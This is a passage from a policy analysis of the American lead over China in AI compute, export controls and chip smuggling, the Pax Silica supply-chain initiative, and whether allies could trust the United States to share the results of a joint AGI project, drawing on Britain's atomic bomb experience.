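Huawei could not sustain even that with Chinese-made HBM alone. Half of its 2026 chips use slower, ordinary memory. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024 or smuggled in during 2025. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

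Two factors explain this small share. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese producers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing for each gigabyte. Together these give Nvidia a nearly 200-fold advantage. By 2028 the first factor should fall to 11 as Chinese memory production grows, but the second should rise to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve, leaving an advantage of about 100-fold. So solving the memory shortage would not be enough for China to catch up. Under an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028.

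The gap is smaller for tasks that depend more on memory speed than on arithmetic, including much of inference, the work of running finished models. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output with only Chinese HBM would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei has chosen to concentrate on inference.

These figures compare what two companies make in a year, not how much compute American and Chinese laboratories can use. Nvidia sells chips to customers in many countries. The figures also leave out chips from Google and Amazon, and from Chinese firms such as Cambricon and Alibaba. Chinese companies also have older Nvidia chips, and McGuire notes that US rules let them rent American chips through cloud services.

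Anthropic cites a more relevant estimate, which puts American compute at roughly 11 times what China's whole AI sector would have. That ratio holds only if Washington tightens its restrictions, so it describes what a stricter policy might achieve rather than the present gap. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls because they would hold back the Chinese laboratories it competes with.

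### Chip sales and smuggling

In December 2025 the Trump administration instead approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best Nvidia chip that China could previously buy. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, they would amount to about 9% of its total computing output for the year. Huawei might make the equivalent of another 4%, which would give China 13% and leave 91% for everyone else, so the gap would shrink from 25-fold to 7-fold.

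Sales on that scale do not seem to have happened. Tom's Hardware describes H200 shipments as stalled in "regulatory limbo". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share of China's AI chip market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Beijing is partly responsible for the lack of American chips, because it earlier blocked imports of a weaker Nvidia model. McGuire thinks it almost certainly did so to bargain for better ones.

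Smuggling and other evasion have helped China more than its legal purchases of the newest chips. By McGuire's count, TSMC breached the controls in 2023 and 2024 by making Huawei nearly three million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before the ban began.

Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close the gap. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese producers could supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch considers that scenario implausible. But a rise from 1% to 11% would greatly shorten the American lead in time.

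### Turning compute into time

Better algorithms let a follower do more with the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale to estimate how quickly algorithms improve. According to Epoch AI's account of the study, the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

Suppose the leader has *k* times as much compute as the follower. If the follower's compute stays fixed, after *t* years of better algorithms it can do what would take 6ᵗ times as much compute today. It reaches the leader's present level when 6ᵗ = *k*, which gives:

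t = ln k / ln 6

For an 11-fold advantage, ln 11 is about 2.40 and ln 6 about 1.79, so the lead is 1.34 years, or 16 months. If the follower's compute also grows by a factor *g* each year, a *k*-fold advantage gives a lead of ln *k* / ln(6*g*) years. If that compute triples each year, the divisor is ln 18, or about 2.89, and the 11-fold lead falls to 10 months.

The inputs in this table are illustrative. The first two rows show how much time each change would add to the lead, and the last two show the total lead.

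| Source of advantage | Factor *k* | Follower's compute fixed | Follower's compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies add 25% to US compute | 1.25 | 1.5 months | 0.9 months |
| Four equal American labs merge | 4 | 9 months | 6 months |
| US has 11 times China's compute | 11 | 16 months | 10 months |
| US has 25 times China's compute | 25 | 22 months | 13 months |

Allied data centres would add only about six weeks to the lead. Merging the American laboratories would add nine months, and the United States could do that without any allies. The same calculation gives 7 to 15 months for the training runs in Forethought's plan, which would be three to ten times larger. Most of that gain would come from putting the money and chips into one project, regardless of who supplied them.

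Each halving of the advantage shortens the lead by 4.6 months if the follower's compute is fixed, so leaks in the export controls could shorten it substantially. Selling China three million H200s would reduce a 25-fold gap to a 7-fold one and shorten the lead by about eight and a half months, more than five times what the allied data centres would add. In Epoch AI's extreme smuggling case, the lead over Huawei would shrink by 16 months even though Nvidia still made nine times as much computing power.

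The formula assumes that both sides start with equally good algorithms, devote the same share of their compute to training, and can each concentrate that compute in one project. It also assumes that the follower's algorithms keep improving at the same rate even if it has few chips for experiments, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader's models except through general progress in algorithms.

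The sixfold rate is also uncertain. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall up to 60-fold in a year. At that rate, an 11-fold advantage would last only seven months. A critic replied that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less. The objection is a good reason not to use 60 as a general rate of progress, but a follower would still benefit from this saving if the leader's algorithms were inefficient.

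### Why the measured gap is smaller

Comparisons of public models put China closer than the formula suggests. For each model whose weights anyone can download, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best of these open-weight models was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew because Moonshot had released nothing better since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

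Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, before its weights were public. Counting from that date would cut the gap at launch to about 52 days. Willison also reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points on another index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 each.

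The gap is larger in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). General tests may miss weaknesses that matter to governments, so a coalition could have a longer lead in hacking than in answering questions or writing code.

The formula can also be used to calculate the compute advantage that corresponds to each of these delays. With the follower's compute fixed, a lag of 93 days corresponds to an advantage of only about 1.6, and a lag of six to seven months corresponds to an advantage of 2.4 to 2.8, neither of which is close to 11 or 25.

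Part of the explanation is that no one laboratory can use all of its country's compute. American companies divide their chips among competing laboratories and use many of them to serve customers. If four equal American laboratories shared an 11-fold national advantage, and a single Chinese laboratory had all of China's compute, each American laboratory would have only 2.75 times as much, which would give a lead of about seven months. But several Chinese companies also compete for chips, so division can explain only part of the difference.

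The comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private, and Anthropic has plotted data from an unreleased model that it uses internally. Anthropic also reports that Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models closed. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than three months, though the American companies probably have more unreleased capability because they have more compute.

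### How the lead leaks

Distillation lets a follower copy some of a stronger model's abilities without copying its weights. The follower sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation and considers it, along with evasion of the chip controls, a main reason they have stayed close behind. Chhabra made the same accusation in the Senate.

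The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) disputes this in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. American laboratories had strengthened their defences against distillation in the months before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, and three US security agencies had acted against it. Chinese companies released no major models for about two months, which many people took as proof that they had depended on copying. K3.1 Pro then almost closed the gap. Moonshot attributes the strength of its previous model, K3, to original work on its architecture and training method.

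This shows that Chinese laboratories can make progress under tighter defences, but not how much they owe to distillation. Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved. It also has an obvious interest in denying the charge, as Anthropic has in making it. Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, since the stronger model has to exist first.

A coalition could reduce distillation by keeping its best models for its own use. But it would then lose the customers who help pay for its chips, and allied companies would lose a benefit of membership. Stricter limits on who may use the models would be a compromise. Anthropic already refuses service to companies with majority owners in China, wherever they operate.

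Smuggled and rented chips also let Chinese laboratories use more compute than China can produce. Knowledge spreads even more easily than chips, because laboratories publish papers, researchers change employers, and a public product can show that a difficult method works before anyone explains how. Chinese companies often release their own models and methods, so an improvement at one can quickly help the others. Export controls do little to stop knowledge from spreading, and a coalition that closed its research to outsiders would also slow the exchange of ideas among its own members.

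### Do algorithms matter more than chips?

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer cast doubt on how much the compute gap matters, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is lower than outsiders had generally guessed.

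Kaplan's post also contains figures on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at this, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored only 137. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. The figures show that pretraining alone is a poor measure of progress, but not that chips are unimportant, because reinforcement learning also takes compute.

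China could attempt a training run below 10²⁶ FLOP with its own chips. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, some 32,000 of them could complete such a run in 90 days. That is less than 4% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. But Huawei's chips are harder to use than this comparison suggests. Half of those it makes in 2026 are designed mainly for inference. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, could not complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

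Efficient training also makes Forethought's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP look too high, since most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and this is the best reason to think that denying chips matters. The cost of the final training run leaves out the many experiments that came before it. Anthropic argued in its May essay that a laboratory with more chips can test more ideas and so find better algorithms. The essay also said that most gains in capability had historically come from using more compute, which is in some tension with Kaplan's account of recent years. Both can be true if companies now gain more from using chips for research than for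 larger training runs.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026) quantifies this argument in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He models the rate of software progress as proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute raised to the power 0.45. With equal labour, an 11-fold advantage in research compute would make progress about 2.9 times as fast (11⁰·⁴⁵ ≈ 2.9). The exponents are assumptions, and the calculation applies only while the leader keeps its discoveries secret. But it suggests that a compute advantage could make the lead grow, whereas the simpler formula treats the advantage as a head start of fixed length.

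Some algorithms also give larger efficiency gains in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by only 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but by four in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A follower confined to small runs could read about such a technique and gain little from it. This would hinder China less if its laboratories can already train at nearly the same scale as American ones.

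AI may increase the advantage of having more research compute. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to an assessment by the evaluation group METR, reported by AP (2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half once the growth in Anthropic's research compute is taken into account, which would make chips more important. METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

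If algorithms improved twice as fast on both sides, a 16-month lead would shrink to eight months, though each month would bring twice as much progress. If only the leader sped up, its lead would grow. Anthropic believes that tighter chip controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The formula's estimate of 16 months falls within that range, but it applies only if the coalition stops most leaks and keeps China's compute from growing quickly.

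## What have the United States and its partners agreed so far?

By December 2026, 25 countries and the European Union had signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains that AI depends on. The signatories say they will cooperate on minerals, chips, energy and data centres, and on protecting sensitive technology. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not commit any government to building AI jointly with the United States.

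### The founding declaration

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched the Pax Silica initiative in Washington on 12 December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed that day: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), which announces a talk by Helberg, lists the same seven. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but the Emirates signed a month later and the Netherlands takes part as a "non-signing partner".

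The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages partnerships in eight areas: software, frontier foundation models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), communications networks, computing and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, transport, mineral processing, and energy. It also aims to reduce "excessive dependencies", make investment more secure, and protect private companies from overcapacity and unfair dumping. It does not name China, although overcapacity and dumping are common Western complaints about Chinese trade.

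The wording leaves almost everything to each government's discretion. The signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "intend". The closest they come to a promise is to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and a government could refuse a partner's request for chips without breaking it. The text has no budget, deadlines, voting rules, penalties, or procedures for leaving or expelling a member. By comparison, the 1964 Intelsat agreement set out each member's payments, votes and notice period for leaving.

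Firmer commitments could come from separate agreements between Washington and each member. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America, Bean calls this a "hub-and-spoke" model and considers it a strength, because the United States can ask each partner for what it does best. The model also means that each ally bargains with Washington alone, whereas Forethought recommends that allies bargain as a group for its joint project.

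### Who has signed

| When | New signatories | Total countries |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February to May 2026 | India, Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal (and the EU) | 24 |
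| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

Published totals of Pax Silica signatories for June differ. Helberg put the total at 24 in IANS's *AI security* (2026), which fits the ten new countries in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). But Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gives nine new parties and a total of 22. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 names, because it includes the EU and the Netherlands but leaves out five of that week's signatories. ITIF counted 25 in August, after Italy joined. The total was still 25 on 22 October, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence think tank.

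The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU as a whole in June. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission presented the initiative as a way to strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business. Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden have also signed individually, but France has not. Some European critics feared that joining would weaken the EU's control over its own export rules and chip policy, but the Declaration does not require the EU to change either. It also contains nothing about regulating AI.

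Taiwan and Canada attended the December launch as guests and remain observers. Bean counts Taiwan among the members, but Taiwan is not on the list of signatories. Few countries have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which probably explains why it takes part without signing. Canada's position is harder to explain, and Bean notes that critics find the initiative's exclusion of Canada and Mexico inconsistent.

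Of the four allied governments that matter most to the chip controls, Japan and South Korea have signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands have not. Some Dutch officials and industry representatives worried in June that further limits on sales to China would hurt ASML.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

The United States issued a second text, the AI Opportunity Statement, at a Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. Thirty-five countries signed it, including some, such as Bahrain, that had not signed the Declaration. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), the signatories support regulation that encourages innovation. They plan to research energy infrastructure and critical minerals together, widen access to computing power, and make it easier for venture capital to flow between their countries. They also agreed to explore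 jointly exporting complete packages of AI technology.

The Statement is even looser than the Declaration. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes signing the Statement as a symbolic agreement with the United States on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision".

Its support for light regulation matches what Helberg said when India joined in February. New India Abroad reported that he declared, "We believe in AI opportunity, not AI trepidation," and promised that Washington would resist burdensome foreign rules. Forethought's joint project, with its ban on large training runs, would need much stricter regulation.

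### The draft letter on China's framework

In August 2026 the State Department was preparing to tell its partners that they would lose their place in the American-led coalition if they also signed up to China's framework, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). China's framework is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 governments had signed in July.

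The department drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. It wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described signing the Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an American official who found it difficult to see how a country could be a credible partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative to promote another. The department declined to comment on the leak.

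The letter would add a new condition, because the Declaration does not forbid members from joining other organisations. Some of the recipients had signed only the looser Statement, not the Declaration. Washington could still enforce the condition by withholding investment or chips from members.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and its reliance on American chips shows how much pressure Washington could apply. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first opened late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. RUSI reports that an American developer is also working with Kazakhstan on a planned $10 billion data centre site for 100,000 AI chips. But Kazakhstan also developed one of its national language models with the Chinese company 01.AI, so choosing either side would harm it.

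On 9 November, Alekeyev (2026) wrote in an opinion article, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, that Washington had not yet sent the letter and that its wording might still change. The recipients therefore apparently had nothing to answer formally. In late August, bne IntelliNews (2026) reported a critical reaction in Kazakhstan and in Uzbekistan, which has signed up to WAICO but also wants closer cooperation with Washington. Alekeyev wrote that the Kazakh government had not commented publicly. It stayed in both WAICO and Pax Silica, and The Times of Central Asia confirms the latter.

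### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten countries signed a further declaration on 15 November 2026, at a retreat that Helberg convened in San Francisco for Pax Silica's founders. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the same ten countries.

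The countries that signed in San Francisco are also the first ten that signed the original Declaration, so they form an inner group within the larger membership. The group includes no EU member, not even Germany. Kazakhstan did not sign in San Francisco, but neither did the other 14 countries that joined Pax Silica after February, so its absence is not evidence that Washington was punishing it.

The ten governments proposed five working groups:

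- innovation policy
- adoption of advanced AI
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

The main new emphasis is preventing others from acquiring or misusing sensitive technology. The governments mention economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers, again without naming China. But they imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and Bureaucracy Times points out that they did not say how they would carry out their commitments.

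### The fund and the first projects

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to work with Congress to allocate $250 million of foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much Congress had approved or how much the department had spent. The department also hopes to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bean names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates as possible investors.

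Even if Congress provides the full $250 million, the money would buy little in this industry. Belfield estimates that one very large training cluster could cost about 1,600 times as much.

The State Department has given the most detail about Pax Pass, a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. Customs authorities would use cryptography to verify shipments and AI to flag those that looked risky, and approved cargo would go through faster. The department opened applications on 12 August and closed them eight days later. It described a commitment of up to $50 million, although the public listing showed total funding of $0. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm any award.

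Bean thinks such a system could help governments enforce export controls on minerals and AI chips by tracking cargo in real time. If it caught smuggled chips, it would help preserve the American lead. But a pilot in Panama would cover only cargo that passes through Panama, and the system's effect on smuggling to China would depend on other countries adopting it.

The planned industrial zone in the Philippines is more ambitious. It would cover about 4,000 acres and host chipmaking and other advanced manufacturing. In May, the head of the Philippine agency in charge said the United States had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. The Philippines remained a member of Pax Silica, so a government can reject American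 terms for a project without having to leave.

### Whether membership changes anything

Helberg argues that the initiative's informality is an advantage. He told IANS that Pax Silica "remains very flexible" and is a "two-way street" in which members help set priorities. He wants it to deliver concrete projects while governments discuss wider technology policy. His examples include Pax Pass, the Philippine zone and the Foundry School, which will work with Stanford University to develop a curriculum in advanced manufacturing.

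Bean broadly accepts the case for Pax Silica. He argues that no country can secure minerals, chips, networks and electricity alone, and that Pax Silica is better placed than any other group of countries to support American technological leadership. But he found few tangible results and no clear partnerships with private companies. He hoped the members would have firm results by the first anniversary, in December 2026, such as investments, agreements to buy minerals, construction work or money in the American budget. He also reports the criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

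Joining requires little of a government, which helps explain how membership grew from seven countries to 25 in less than eight months. For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence of what a government would do if Washington asked it to give up sales to China. Access to American technology gives members a stronger reason to cooperate than the Declaration does. Middle East AI News reported that in February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a system of assurances designed to meet Pax Silica's compliance demands. A company that needs American chips has reason to offer such assurances whether or not its government has signed anything.

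### Comparing Pax Silica with the proposed coalitions

Pax Silica is an incomplete supply-chain bloc because its members have no common export rules. In the Declaration, they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government free to set its own. Stanciuc writes that the framework pushes members towards coordinated export controls, and the working group on technology security might eventually draft some. The Dutch restriction on ASML's most advanced machines predates Pax Silica by years and, for now, does not depend on it. The joint exports in the AI Opportunity Statement would not limit China's access, since their purpose is to sell AI technology to other countries.

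The Declaration does not provide for shared training runs or model weights, or for joint decisions about AGI. Frontier models appear only in its list of areas for partnership, and access to technology would not give members ownership or control of it. Published accounts of the two later texts describe no such arrangements. The joint research in the AI Opportunity Statement covers energy and minerals, and one of November's working groups will help members adopt advanced AI that others have built.

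The Washington Model, a set of voluntary rules for safe AI development, is the closest thing to a common safety policy. Alekeyev considers it part of Pax Silica. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. All six are American, so the rules give allied governments no say over how these companies develop AGI.

A joint project would also need different members. Of the nine founding countries in Forethought's plan, the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Germany have signed the Declaration. The Netherlands and Canada take part without having signed, and New Zealand is neither a member nor an observer. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are not among the nine, but they belong to the inner group that signed in San Francisco. Their cheap energy and investment funds are valuable to a supply-chain bloc, but neither is a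 democracy, and the members of a joint project would have to decide whether to trust them with the model weights.

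## Would allies join, and could they trust the United States to share?

Most American allies would probably join a joint AGI project, because staying out would leave them with even less influence over the technology. They would find it harder to trust the United States to share the results, because they would contribute money, researchers and chips before AGI existed and receive most of their reward afterwards, when Washington might no longer need them. Britain struck a similar bargain over the atomic bomb in 1943, and Congress cut Britain off three years later. In June 2026 the US government, without warning, barred foreigners from using two of the best American AI models.

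### What each side would gain

Allied money would reduce the financial risk to the United States. Belfield expects governments to borrow for a project this large, and he thinks lenders might charge less interest if several countries shared the debt than if the United States borrowed the full amount alone.

Washington would probably value secure chip supplies more than money. Allies could promise the project first access to advanced chips and, as Forethought suggests, agree to sell the best ones to nobody else. They could also help persuade ASML and TSMC to expand production, and require their chip companies to strengthen their defenses against hackers. The companies would not have to lose money by turning away Chinese customers if the project bought enough to replace those sales.

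Britain and Canada could contribute researchers, who might hesitate to work on a project that left their own countries powerless. Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap, plentiful electricity. A joint project would also look more legitimate, and Belfield thinks an adversary would find it harder to portray it as one country's grab for power.

How much Washington would concede in return depends on what its leaders expect from AI. Forethought compares two cases. If they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, the main attraction of a joint project is sharing the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, they would give up much more to secure the project. Forethought considers a joint project more likely in the second case, but thinks the first case is more probable.

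Allies would get to use the models, share in the profits and have some say in decisions, though the voting shares in Forethought's plan leave most decisions to Washington. Their alternatives are worse. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, describes the choice between relying on foreign AI and avoiding it. Relying on it leaves a country dependent on a supplier that can copy its data, raise prices or withdraw the service, while avoiding it means falling behind in productivity, science and military power. Even a minority share in the leading project is attractive to a government facing that choice.

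The United States could do without a formal project more easily than its allies could do without access to AGI. Allied data centres would add only about six weeks to the American lead, and American companies can already buy allied chips. The allies' best hope of better terms is therefore to threaten something the United States already depends on.

### The threats allies could make

Refusing to supply chipmaking machines, memory or finished chips would do the most damage, because American companies could not quickly replace them all. But the damage would come slowly, because machines that ASML has already delivered would keep printing chips, at least until they needed servicing, and existing data centres would keep running. ASML also uses light sources built in California, so Washington could retaliate against it directly.

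The allies' dependence on American defence makes the threat riskier still. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for protection against China, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. Belfield doubts that, if Washington withdrew, the East Asian allies would provide for their own defence or Britain and France would extend their nuclear protection. The Dutch government is under less pressure from China than Tokyo or Seoul, so it could probably resist Washington for longer, but it would need Japanese and South Korean support to put the whole supply chain at risk.

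Supplying China instead would be self-defeating for Japan and South Korea, since they would be arming the country they most want the United States to deter. A more limited step is more plausible, such as the Netherlands letting ASML sell China slightly better machines, which some Dutch officials and companies might welcome on commercial grounds. Washington would have to take this possibility seriously, because each halving of its compute advantage could shorten its lead by several months.

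Forethought also mentions that allies could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. Neither would directly endanger an ally's defence. But a democracy would struggle to stop its researchers from moving abroad, and some would take American citizenship. Closing the market would deprive American companies of revenue that pays for chips, but it would also deprive allied companies of the best AI. The European Union could make that threat more forcefully than any single country because it has far more customers.

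The most extreme threats on Forethought's list are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. It is hard to imagine countries that depend on American protection making such threats. Even Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons, relies on American-made Trident missiles to carry them.

Forethought replies that governments may behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close and that losing control of it would leave them powerless. It also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would be conceding so little. That is a good reason to expect Washington to offer allies a minority share, but no reason to expect more. A frightened ally might also cling to American protection instead of risking it. Allies would have more leverage if they acted together, which is harder when each negotiates separately with Washington, as under Pax Silica.

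### Why American promises might not last

Even allies that won good terms would face what political scientists call a commitment problem, where one side will later have reason to break its promises and nobody can force it to keep them.

A simple model shows why AGI makes this problem severe. Let *V* be the yearly value of AGI to whoever controls it, *s* the share promised to the partners, and *D* the yearly damage that the partners could do if the host cheated them. A host that cares only about its own gain keeps its promise as long as:

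D > sV

Under Forethought's plan, the other shareholders would together own 48% of the project, so *s* would be 0.48. If AGI were worth $1 trillion a year, they would need to be able to do at least $480 billion of damage a year to make cheating unprofitable. If the value rose to $10 trillion, they would need ten times as much leverage. But their leverage would probably be shrinking, because AGI would replace much of what they had contributed.

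AGI would replace some allied contributions faster than others. It could do the work of foreign researchers almost immediately, and its profits could soon replace foreign money. Replacing chipmaking machines would take longer, because even a perfect design needs factories, suppliers and testing. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would therefore keep their leverage longer than Britain, Canada or Australia, whose main contributions are talent, intelligence ties and energy.

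This model leaves out some reasons the United States might keep its promises. American leaders might value their alliances, and Americans who feared a concentration of power at home might want foreign governments to keep watching the project. Washington would also need allied bases and chip supplies while China remained a close rival, so its promises would be least secure if the coalition won by a wide margin.

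Paying in stages would give allies leverage at first. In Belfield's plan, members decide every one to two years whether to fund another generation of chips, so the United States would have to satisfy them to get the next payment. They would lose that leverage after the final payment, when the United States would no longer need their money, and they might not know which payment was the final one until AGI had already arrived.

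### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain's experience in the 1940s is the closest historical case. In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in showing that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. British officials were cautious about giving up their independence and refused, although this was when Britain had the most to offer. By late 1942 the American project had overtaken Britain's, and after Washington sharply restricted the information it would share in January 1943, Britain had to ask for a partnership.

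The Quebec Agreement restored cooperation that August. Besides the promises about using the bomb, it barred each country from giving information to third parties without the other's consent. It created a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian. Churchill also agreed to let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war. In September 1944, at Hyde Park, New York, he and Roosevelt signed a second secret paper that promised full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it.

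Belfield thinks Britain and Canada mainly handed over research and scientists to an American project that excluded them from decisions. Britain formally had more influence, because the agreement required its consent to use the bomb, and its representatives consented to its use against Japan in July 1945. But they were approving an American plan, and refusing would have put the whole partnership at risk.

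The promises did not last long in peacetime. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials could not find their copy of the Hyde Park paper. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It banned the government from sharing information on making nuclear weapons with any other country, including Britain. The Quebec Agreement had been kept secret, which hid it from Germany during the war but also meant that most members of Congress did not know they were breaking a promise.

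Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. Scientists who had worked on the American project brought back much of the necessary knowledge. Britain also had some influence over uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the Americans wanted. In January 1948 it let the United States take the Congo's output for two years and gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. In return it received only limited technical information. Full cooperation on weapons resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik.

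So allies can recover from a broken promise if they control something scarce and can build the technology themselves. But Britain took 12 years to recover. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, 12 years would bring 120 years' worth, and an excluded ally might never catch up. Its returning researchers could explain how the project had trained its model, but they could not reproduce the model quickly without the weights and enough chips.

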